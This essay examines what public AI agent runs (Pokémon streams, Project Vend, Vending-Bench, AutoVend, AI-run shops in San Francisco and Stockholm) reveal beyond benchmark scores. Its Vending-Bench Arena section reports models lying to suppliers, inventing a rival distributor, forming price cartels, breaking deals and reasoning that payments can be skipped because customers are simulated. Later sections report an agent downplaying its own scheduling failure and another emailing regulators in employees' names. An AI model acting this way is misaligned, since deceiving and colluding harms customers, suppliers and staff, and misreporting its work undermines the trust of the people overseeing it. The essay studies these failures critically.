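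Hu also wondered whether Anthropic had trained Fable 5 specifically on Pokémon, since the stream was well known and FireRed appeared in the launch announcement. Hu found no evidence that it had, and stream viewers reasonably argued that Anthropic would probably have done so a year earlier, if at all.

### Reasoning or sight

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model that could write out extended reasoning before answering. Anthropic credited this ability, together with the model's training as an agent, for its three badges. The launch chart compares 3.7 Sonnet only with older models that lacked the reasoning mode, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two. Users could turn the mode off, so a Pokémon run without it would have been a simple way to test its effect.

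Reasoning training alone is unlikely to explain the later gains. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 could all reason at length, but all stopped at the same obstacles. In Team Rocket Edition, Fable 5 wrote 80% more text than in FireRed but made about a third of the progress, so more reasoning did not make up for missing knowledge. In *SpeedrunBench*, every model ran at its highest reasoning setting, yet Grok 4.6 needed three times as many frames as Opus 5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not reach the first badge.

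Reasoning may still be necessary, since the only Claude models to get beyond the early game had it, and a model that sees every switch must still work out how to get a boulder onto each one. But extra reasoning is of limited use when the model misreads the picture. Opus 4.6 solved one boulder puzzle in Victory Road by trial and error, but the later puzzles had too many squares for this to be practical. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game.

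This makes better vision the most likely reason that Opus 4.7 got through, but some viewers think Opus 4.6 mainly lacked a sensible strategy. It often noticed the switch, but it seldom thought to look for an unusual tile before it started pushing, and when it did, a ladder or something else on the screen would distract it. Opus 4.7 also had longer button sequences and happened not to have Dig, the move that had let earlier models abandon half-solved puzzles. Labelling the switches for Opus 4.6, as Joel Zhang's harness labelled tiles for Gemini, would help settle the question. If Opus 4.6 still failed, poor vision could not have been its only problem.

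## Progress in the shops, and profit as a measure

No single number captures Claude's progress at Pokémon, because distance, step counts and the amount of help from the harness often lead to different conclusions. A shop seems to avoid this problem, since its owner can measure its profit. Andon Labs and Anthropic told their agents to make a profit, and the agents of 2026 make far more than those of early 2025, at least in simulations.

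Profit is a good measure because it adds up many decisions and weights each one by what it costs. In its simplest form,

profit = units sold × (price − unit cost) − rent, wages, fees and waste.

An agent that sets excellent prices sells little if its machine is empty half the time, and an agent that keeps the machine full by overbuying loses money on expired goods. Scoring pricing and stocking separately could make both agents look competent.

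The formula also shows where profit can mislead. Units sold depend on demand, and few shops have customers like Anthropic's engineers, who ordered tungsten cubes for fun. Some people visit an AI-run shop once, out of curiosity. And if people restock the shop, sign its contracts or repair its software without charging, the shop looks more profitable than it is.

Sales alone are a worse measure than profit. By August 2025, Andon Labs had sold more than $14,000 of goods from its seven office machines, or about $2,000 per machine, but these figures don't show whether the goods sold for more than they cost.

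### Claudius with better tools

Claudius lost money in Project Vend's first phase, partly by selling goods for less than it had paid. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added tools aimed at particular failures. Claudius got software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, so it could look up what it had promised. Its inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. It could compare suppliers in a web browser and create payment links to collect money before ordering unusual items. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for goods itself, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything.

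Money-losing weeks became rare. The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Anthropic joked that a cynic might question expanding a shop that could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations, so extra machines may explain part of any growth in the total. They don't explain the disappearance of loss-making weeks as easily, although a profit in one city can mask a loss in another. It is harder to tell which change helped, because Anthropic replaced the model, the instructions and the tools during the same months. Anthropic suspects that a lack of tools had held Claudius back in the first phase. It could have checked by giving the new tools to the old model, but it reports no such comparison.

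Some of the new profit came from an agent called Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise for the staff. Its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself. If Andon Labs paid for the machine and never charged the shop for it, Clothius's success was partly due to its supplier's investment.

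People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents resolve problems with customers. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", but it doesn't report how much that support cost.

### Why Seymour Cash added little

Anthropic brought in Seymour Cash, the chief executive, to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on Slack.

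After Seymour arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. Seymour denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. The number of refunds tripled, and the number of store credits doubled.

A refund usually costs a shop much more than a discount. If the shop gave 100 discounts of $1 each and 10 refunds of $5 each in one month, they would cost it $150. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which would cost $170. These numbers are only an illustration, since Anthropic published the ratios and not the amounts. If the shop had started with five refunds instead of 10, the same changes would have saved it money. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour.

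Seymour also made arithmetic mistakes. In a message that Anthropic published, it congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and set out the position for the quarter: a target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been

$15,000 − $2,649.20 = $12,350.80,

so Seymour was $63.55 out. Perhaps it took one of the figures from an earlier or later point in the day. The error was too small to hurt the shop, but a manager whose main job was to set numerical targets should have got this right, and a spreadsheet would have. The target itself was also a poor one, because a shop can reach $15,000 in revenue by selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Seymour did add a rule against margins under 50%.

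Anthropic explains that Seymour had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. Suppose each would grant 30% of unreasonable requests. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of those requests. If they always made the same mistakes, both would approve 30%, and having Seymour as manager would prevent none of the mistakes. Their mistakes were probably similar, since Seymour often learned of a customer's troubles from Claudius, which was already sympathetic to the customer.

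A second copy of a model can still be useful if it does a different job. On the Pokémon stream, the critic eventually noticed that Claude was going in circles. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped partly because it took over merchandise, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Comparing Seymour with Clothius is somewhat unfair to Seymour, because staff were keen to buy merchandise but no customer wanted stricter management.

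### A simulated year

Simulations let researchers compare models under the same conditions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor to the original benchmark. The starting money and daily fee are unchanged, but the agent now manages its vending machine for a simulated year. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, and even honest ones try to get a good price. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs based these complications on what had happened with its real machines. It also gave the agent better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

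The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so an agent can no longer do well by hoarding stock. But this also rewards an agent for running down its stock before the last day, which would be a mistake in a shop that was going to stay open.

These are some of the balances on Andon Labs' leaderboard in late September 2026, each an average of five runs:

| Rank | Model | Balance after one year |
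|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| 5 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |
| 9 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead, but the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro when it came out. By September, it had dropped to eighth place.

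The models in the original benchmark tended to stop selling partway through, but Andon Labs now finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. They also buy cheaply, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. This is good evidence that newer models can stay on a task for much longer. The current simulation differs from the original, so the dollar amounts can't be compared directly.

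According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. The estimate does not come from a person playing for a simulated year.

Andon Labs also fitted a straight line to the successive records, which rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. But a line through records can only go up, since it leaves out every new model that did worse than an older one, and progress need not stay linear. GPT-6 Astra alone beat the previous record by more than $4,300.

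The balance also leaves out the cost of the model. Andon Labs reports that a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, 80 million tokens would cost $800. GPT-6 Astra's balance would easily cover that, but it would take more than a tenth of GPT-5.5's. Andon Labs plots scores against cost separately.

### Twenty machines and a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger business and compared them with an ordinary computer program. Each agent managed 20 vending machines at factories, offices, housing blocks, commercial sites and campuses for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a choice of 1,372 products. Orders took three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to a machine cost a flat 35 yuan. Goods expired after 30 or 90 days, and the agent paid a fine of 1,000 yuan for every expired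 item it sold.

The researchers built the simulated customers from six months of sales records from 99 real machines. When they tested the simulation on eight weeks of sales it had not used, it came within 0.7% of the total volume. They could not run the same check on how customers respond to price changes, so those responses are assumptions.

The comparison program follows standard rules for managing stock. One of them balances the cost of running out against the cost of having too much. If *u* is the profit lost on each missing item and *o* is the cost of each leftover one, the shop should stock enough to meet demand in a share

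*u* / (*u* + *o*)

of periods. If a missed sale costs 2 yuan and a leftover item costs 0.50 yuan, the shop should stock enough for 80% of periods. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocks every week, and adjusts prices by trying small changes. It uses only information that the agents could also see.

Only one of the five models did better than this program:

| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Shelf space filled | Profit lost through pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
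|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 30.18 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 65% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 3.29 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 set the best prices and wasted the least stock, partly because it stocked little. A given machine was empty on about a quarter of the days. GPT-6.1 Sol had the worst prices by the researchers' estimate, but it made the most money because it kept its machines full of products that people wanted. Ranking these two models by their pricing instead of their final assets would have reversed their order, which is a good reason to measure profit.

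All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, so the agents built profitable businesses. But in 13 of the runs, the business grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although the agents had more sales data by then. Weather and holidays changed over the same period, so this doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

Some of the agents made mistakes that a person with a spreadsheet would probably have caught. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had three units left in total. The simulator rejected the orders, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it placed the same four impossible orders and corrected them in the same way. Kimi K3 ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times. One of the products had sold nothing in that period, and the warehouse already held 2,158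 units of it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid the 35-yuan fee to visit a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the day before, and added four items.

Shi and colleagues ran each model three times in a single simulated world, and Kimi K3's results varied a lot between runs. They did not test the most expensive Claude models. Their finding that a simple program can beat most agents is still a useful warning about Vending-Bench 2, whose leaderboard compares language models only with each other.

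### From giving goods away to fixing prices

Claudius gave its customers too much. In simulations, some newer models have the opposite fault, lying to suppliers and conspiring with competitors to keep prices high.

The best evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run their own machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Claude World, a site that relays Andon Labs' findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three competing models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The model also got a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also buying from others.

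Andon Labs saw similar conduct in Claude Opus 4.7 but much less in Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the newer model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors did, and that it scored worse. The old tactics returned in Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it invented a rival distributor with lower prices to get a better deal, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. In other simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

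An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also tried to fix prices in July 2026, when it competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A cartel member can gain by undercutting the agreed price. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents on a third of the sales. If one lowers its price to $2.14 and customers always choose the cheapest machine, it earns 64 cents on every sale, almost three times as much in total. The advantage lasts only until the others respond, and the simulated customers may not care about one cent, but this incentive is why a cartel needs some way to punish cheats.

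According to the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarises the TechCrunch report, Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, and ignored complaints from customers it owed refunds.

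Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished this contest with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is also its score on Andon Labs' leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2, where each agent plays alone, so the magazine has probably confused the two tests.

Dishonest models did not reliably earn more. Fable 5 lied and Opus 4.8 apparently did not, but neither is among the ten best models on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with honest tactics, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, relayed in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but was citing Andon Labs' results. Opus 4.8's better behaviour may not be the only reason for its lower score. According to a post collected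 by Backlist, which cites the model's system card, Opus 4.8 was not robust against adversarial agents. If so, it lost money partly because others took advantage of it, as happened to Claudius.

The same training could make a model too generous in one situation and too ruthless in another, and these situations were very different. Claudius dealt with friendly people who chatted with it for hours, while the agents in Vending-Bench 2 deal with programs and are told they will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Andon Labs lists the weather, the season and the price among the things that affect sales, but does not mention the shop's reputation. If reputation has no effect, an agent can raise its score by refusing a refund without losing later sales. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an Inc. interview in which Lukas Petersson also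 blames training, which he says is making models "more ruthless" in following goals.

The agents may also behave worse because they know nobody will get hurt. Andon Labs raised this at a 2026 conference, and a slide from the talk (AI Engineer, 2026) quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. TechFeed contrasts the Arena results with Anthropic's own tests, in which Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Both findings could be right, because the tests put the model in different situations. Petersson doesn't accept that misconduct in a simulation is harmless, since nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

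Andon Labs could separate these explanations by running one model in both settings and checking whether it also lies to real suppliers. Its physical shops come close to such a test.

### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month. The $100,000 that Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, would cover about 13 months of the three-year lease if Luna spent it on nothing else. If the goods cost the shop half their selling price, Luna would need sales of about $500 a day to pay the rent, before any wages.

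Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. It found painters and contractors, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants, and chose the stock, including candles, art prints, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. To buy something, customers can pick up a phone in the shop and ask Luna. Petersson and Axel Backlund signed the lease, and human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna told Sherwood News that a person at Andon Labs handles its "fiscal operations" and certain approvals.

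The shop's losses are hard to interpret. Andon Labs chose to take on a large fixed cost, and its staff were not all trying to make money. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the store lead says "we're not pushing sales". Publicity brings in visitors whom a normal shop wouldn't have. In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna concedes that curiosity about AI brings in some customers but will not sustain a three-year lease. New shops often lose money, and there is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

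Luna's mistakes as a manager are easier to judge than its profit. It once scheduled nobody to work for three days, and Backlund told ABC7 News (*This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*) that Luna then wrote messages playing this down. This is milder than any of the dishonesty in the Arena, and it is the best-documented case from a real shop.

In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker for the first time. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. According to Barmann, the worker also went on a snack run with the company card after Luna withdrew its approval.

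Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. A remaining employee confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires.

Luna took too long to fire the worker, which was a more serious fault than the ruthlessness suggested by headlines about an AI firing a human. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. As with Claude in Mt. Moon, a missing note made the agent's behaviour worse for a long time, and an outsider had to point this out. Luna then chose a replacement too quickly, recommending someone who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

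Andon Labs, as the legal employer, guarantees the workers' pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. As a result, Luna has never had to run a shop where a bad month puts wages at risk.

The shop had made no profit by mid-August. An SFGate reporter visited in September, and the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes no customers, nothing useful and money disappearing fast. One visit can't show how busy a shop usually is, but the losses are consistent with the earlier reports.

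The shop was still open in December. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, and the screen displays an unlabeled sum of $26,247.21. If this is the bank balance, the shop has used up almost three-quarters of its starting money in eight months. It could also be the shop's total sales. Andon Labs changed the model while the shop was running, so the shop's final profit or loss will not measure any single model's performance.

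### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also signed the lease for the Stockholm café and left the agent, Mona, to arrange permits, suppliers and staff. Mona made a list of tasks that included registering as a food business and paying a $13,000 deposit. It hired two baristas and manages them over Slack.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives the café's revenue for its first two weeks as 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,659. This is about $333 a day, and the café had to pay for ingredients, rent and two baristas out of it. Mona also sold one customer 300 coffees to give away, for $952, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the revenue includes both deals, they made up about 27% of it. They were good ideas, but the startup was probably paying for publicity, and a café with a human manager would have attracted less publicity.

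Mona made its worst purchases because it did not understand the kitchen. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and when the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too fast. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

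Other mistakes were more like those in *AutoVend*. Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. A barista came in on a day off to receive one that arrived at 5 a.m. The café's profit reflects the barista's time only if the café paid for it.

Mona also sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees. The employees might have had to explain the emails, but the café's profit would not show this problem unless the city imposed a fine.

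## Do open-ended runs show what benchmarks miss?

The emails that Mona sent in its employees' names would not show up in the Stockholm café's accounts, and people who value the public runs make a similar point about AI testing as a whole. They think benchmark scores leave out failures that appear only when an agent works for weeks and people watch. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

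1. A short task with a score cannot reveal failures that take thousands of dependent steps to develop.
2. The public runs last long enough for these failures to develop.
3. The failures come from the model and not from the harness or the other conditions of the run.
4. The same failures will occur when companies give agents real work.

If all four are true, a company considering an agent for a long job can learn things from these runs that it could not learn from a benchmark score.

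### What a short test can catch

If two agents each pick up a serious false belief about once in 2,000 steps, about 5% of their attempts at a 100-step test would include one. If one agent needs 500 steps on average to correct itself, it would do so before the test ended in fewer than a fifth of those attempts. If the other needs 5,000, it would do so in fewer than one in 50. The two would get nearly the same score, although the one slower to correct itself would do far worse over a long run.

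A tester can trigger many of the well-known failures within a few steps by setting up the right situation. Chen and colleagues got a model to repeat itself by cutting one step from its history, and Fraile Navarro reproduced the agent Paul's loss of its role after a single automatic message.

These testers knew which situation to set up because someone had already seen the failure in a longer run. Short tests can measure a known failure, but they are a poor way to find a new one. A test that starts in the middle of a run also can't show how long an agent would take to recover if nobody stopped it.

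The main difference between benchmarks and public runs is how freely people can interact with the agent, not length. Vending-Bench is a scored benchmark, and one of its agents wrote to the FBI, but its simulated customers could only choose whether to buy drinks. None could propose a contract for January onions, which a real employee did in a few messages because employees could suggest anything to the shop. Nobody writing a test for shopkeepers would have thought to include a 1958 law on onion trading or to check whether the agent claimed to be wearing a blazer.

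The first premise would be stronger if it were about openness instead of length, because a test can show only the failures its design allows. After a public run reveals a failure, designers can add it to the next test. Andon Labs did this when it based the dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 on its experience with real vending machines.

### Long runs and long tasks

Claude Opus 4.5's run lasted about 230,000 steps, but an agent can run for a long time on a short task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, explains the difference in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

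By this standard, much of Claudius's month in the office was a series of short tasks. A request for chips on Monday had little to do with a request for chocolate milk on Tuesday. The tasks depended on one another mainly through the stock, the cash and the promises Claudius had made, and it lost money on all three. Pokémon Red is a single connected task, but people report finishing it in about 26 hours. Claude's weeks in one building added a lot of repetition but few new decisions that depended on earlier ones.

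The repetition is still useful evidence, because an agent can repeat itself for 50,000 steps only if the run is allowed to last that long. METR limits its agents' time and tokens, so an agent that would have recovered the next day counts as a failure, as does one that would never have recovered. Viewers of the Pokémon stream could tell the two apart. The second premise is therefore true of the Pokémon runs but only partly true of the shops.

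### Careful reasoning and poor play

Viewers of the first public stream noticed a striking contrast between what Claude wrote and what it did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored well on exam-style tests and reasoned carefully before each move, yet *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* judged it "definitely not PhD-level" and worse than a six-year-old.

The post quotes a friend of its author who had watched a lot of the stream. The friend noticed that Claude could train its Pokémon or move towards the next town, but not both at once. When heading somewhere, it fought a few battles while the team was healthy, then gave up on training as soon as the team was moderately hurt. It also didn't change its goal when its situation changed. For example, it didn't decide that the team was too weak to get through and should gain some levels and leave.

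An exam question usually gives the model the facts and the goal to reason from. In a Pokémon cave, Claude had to establish the facts and choose the goal itself. If it was wrong about which side of the mountain it was on, sound reasoning would send it the wrong way, and better reasoning would do so more consistently. Someone reading that reasoning can check the logic, but not whether the starting point is true.

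Exams therefore miss a part of the job that is easy for people. The friend remarked that a squirrel keeps track of its goals and of reality better than most language models do, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model. The squirrel comparison is only an impression, but the distinction between reasoning and getting the facts right explains what happened at Mt. Moon well.

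This contrast doesn't yet show that the model was at fault. If Claude misread its position because it received poor screenshots and a sparse record of its past, a better harness might have fixed the problem without any change to Claude. Changing the harness alone added at least 35 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and the PokéAgent organisers' harness got further than general-purpose coding agents did with the same models. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that the Claude stream is the best test of the underlying model because rival streams gave their models much more help. But a harness that gives little help can also distort the result, as ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness did.

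Similar failures appeared in different harnesses, which suggests that the harness alone did not cause them. Claude and Gemini both let their Pokémon teams faint on purpose, and both held a false belief for many hours, although different people wrote their harnesses and different companies trained the models. The models in Vending-Bench also made similar mistakes about delivery dates, but this is weaker evidence because all nine used the same harness.

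The objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what Claude is capable of, because a better harness might have shown more. It matters less to a company deciding whether to use a particular agent, because the company will also be using a model with a harness and will lose money if the combination fails, whichever part is at fault.

### One run, and nobody to compare it with

Most of the public results come from one run per model, so an apparent difference between two models may be due to chance. If two equally good models would each finish the game in half of their attempts, there is a 50% chance that one finishes its only run and the other doesn't.

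METR's data suggest that luck matters less than this. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that METR expected it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If long games are similar, a second run would often end like the first. This fits the Claude stream, where Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both got stuck at the boulder puzzles. The objection that conditions changed from run to run is much harder to answer. A viewer can't tell how much of Opus 4.7's success came from the new model and how much from the longer button sequences that David Hershey allowed it.

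The runs also lack a matched human baseline. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the work under the same instructions as the agents. Even this comparison is imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the resulting time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The baselines for Pokémon are weaker, consisting only of reported times from people who finished the game and some childhood memories of playing it.

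*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) suggests comparing players by the computation they use. The post assumes about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a child's brain and about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token a frontier model processes. At these rates, a child who plays for 25 hours uses

25 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is as much as a model uses for 225 million tokens. Fable 5 wrote about 513,000 tokens to get through roughly a tenth of FireRed in Qingze Hu's test, so it might write about five million in a whole game, and the post concludes that Claude is significantly more efficient than the child. But a model also reads. If a full game took 20,000 steps and the model processed 11,250 tokens at each one, it would reach 225 million. The answer therefore depends on how one counts text that the model has read before, and on an estimate for the brain that could be wrong by a large factor.

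### Funny stories and who tells them

People mostly hear about the shops and streams through anecdotes, and they share the funniest ones. Few people would share a clip of Opus 4.5 crossing Mt. Moon in 1,000 steps. This selection is a small problem for the Pokémon streams, because anyone could watch the whole broadcast and some viewers logged where the steps went. It is a larger problem for Project Vend, because Anthropic chose which messages to publish. Readers can learn that Claudius once claimed to wear a blazer, but not how many ordinary conversations it had for each strange one.

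The organisers also had something to gain. Anthropic sells models for agents, Andon Labs sells its skill at testing them, and OpenAI promoted the o3 stream on its own forum. The onion contract is unflattering to the company that published it, which is a reason to believe it happened. However, an endearing failure by an older model is also good publicity and makes the company look candid. The organisers' interests are more a reason to suspect that they left things out, such as the cost of the human support, than to doubt the stories they told.

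AI developers can also be involved in benchmark evaluations of their own models. METR (2026) stated in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required the right to review and approve the post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. But other people can often repeat a benchmark with the same tasks, while nobody can repeat the month-long shop run in Anthropic's office.

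### From the stream to the workplace

The demonstrations give the least support to the fourth premise. Claudius's customers were AI researchers who enjoyed tricking it, and few offices have tasks like Pokémon's boulder puzzles. An agent in an ordinary workplace would also have colleagues who could correct its mistakes. The friend quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* guessed that Claude would get about ten times further with some human guidance once an hour, and concluded that one employee might be able to supervise ten weak agents.

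That guess supports the objection, but supervision takes time and doesn't always work. An employee supervising ten agents has six minutes an hour for each, and in that time has to notice if one agent's notes are false. Luna had people around it every day in San Francisco and still lost track of its attendance policy for months. Luna and Mona show that some of the failures carry over, at least to small shops that an AI company runs as experiments.

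Evidence from ordinary work is better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This supports the general claim behind the public runs, that a model can have the highest scores and still not do a job well enough. But the study looked at results, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would repeat particular failures from those runs, such as falling for forged board papers or searching a building for a month.

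### What the forecasts got right

If watching these runs teaches people something that benchmark scores don't, it should help them predict what happens next. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* ended with a prediction of sorts in March 2025. It suggested that "some new paradigm is yet required" for forecasts of human-level AI within two years to come true, and that anyone who watched the stream for a couple of hours would agree.

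Claude finished Pokémon Red 14 months later. Viewers credited steady gains in vision, note-taking and willingness to change approach, along with some new tools, rather than a new paradigm. The model that got stuck already had extended reasoning, the biggest change of the period, and knowledge of the game's walkthroughs.

The post made a claim about human-level AI, not Pokémon, and two years from March 2025 have not quite passed. It also said that the short timelines might still be right. It accurately described Claude's weaknesses, which also held back several later models, but it was wrong to treat a persistent failure as a sign that the existing approach couldn't fix it.

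Forecasts about the stream on Metaculus, a site where people enter probabilities for future events, erred the other way. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on 11 March 2025, and an early snapshot showed a median forecast of 13 July 2025. The middle half of the distribution ran from 12 June to 4 September, with only a 4.9% chance that Claude would not finish by the end of the year. A later snapshot showed an estimate of after 31 December 2025. Claude finished about ten months after the early median.

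The early forecast came from five people and the later one from eight, too few to judge forecasters in general. Forecasts on a separate question for 2026 were more accurate. From February, those forecasters mostly expected Claude to finish in May or June. By then they could see how fast Opus 4.6 had reached the last cave, and they had a year of detailed records.

Forecasts based on benchmarks also had problems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from 14 January 2026 of the longest software tasks a model could complete half the time. Cotra, who later joined METR, expected that by the end of the year these would be tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The trend in METR's figures alone had suggested a little under 20 hours. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was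 much too low. METR's figure for November was about a working week, at the top of the range.

Cotra had also given an 80% chance that in 2026 an AI would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than the Claude stream provided. *Hurtling through 2026*, which scored these January forecasts in August, counts this as achieved. It cites Opus 4.7's win in about 112,000 steps and Fable 5's completion of FireRed in about 50 hours. According to a comment on *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, Fable 5 finished about an hour faster than GPT-5.5, which had a much larger harness. The verdict is reasonable for speed, but no ten-year-old played under the same conditions.

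AI progress in mathematics ran well ahead of Cotra's January forecast, but nobody had clearly shown an agent organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which Cotra had thought 80% likely within the year. An agent can apparently handle each part, such as writing the invitation, counting replies and ordering a cake that suits the guests' diets. It is less clear whether an agent can do the whole job reliably, and a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. The public runs led people to expect this kind of gap, although forecasters who relied on the runs predicted the timing of progress no better than those who relied on benchmarks.

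### Measuring length in human time

Benchmark designers have responded to the same gap by making their tests longer, repeating them and including messier work, as Andon Labs did with Vending-Bench 2. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

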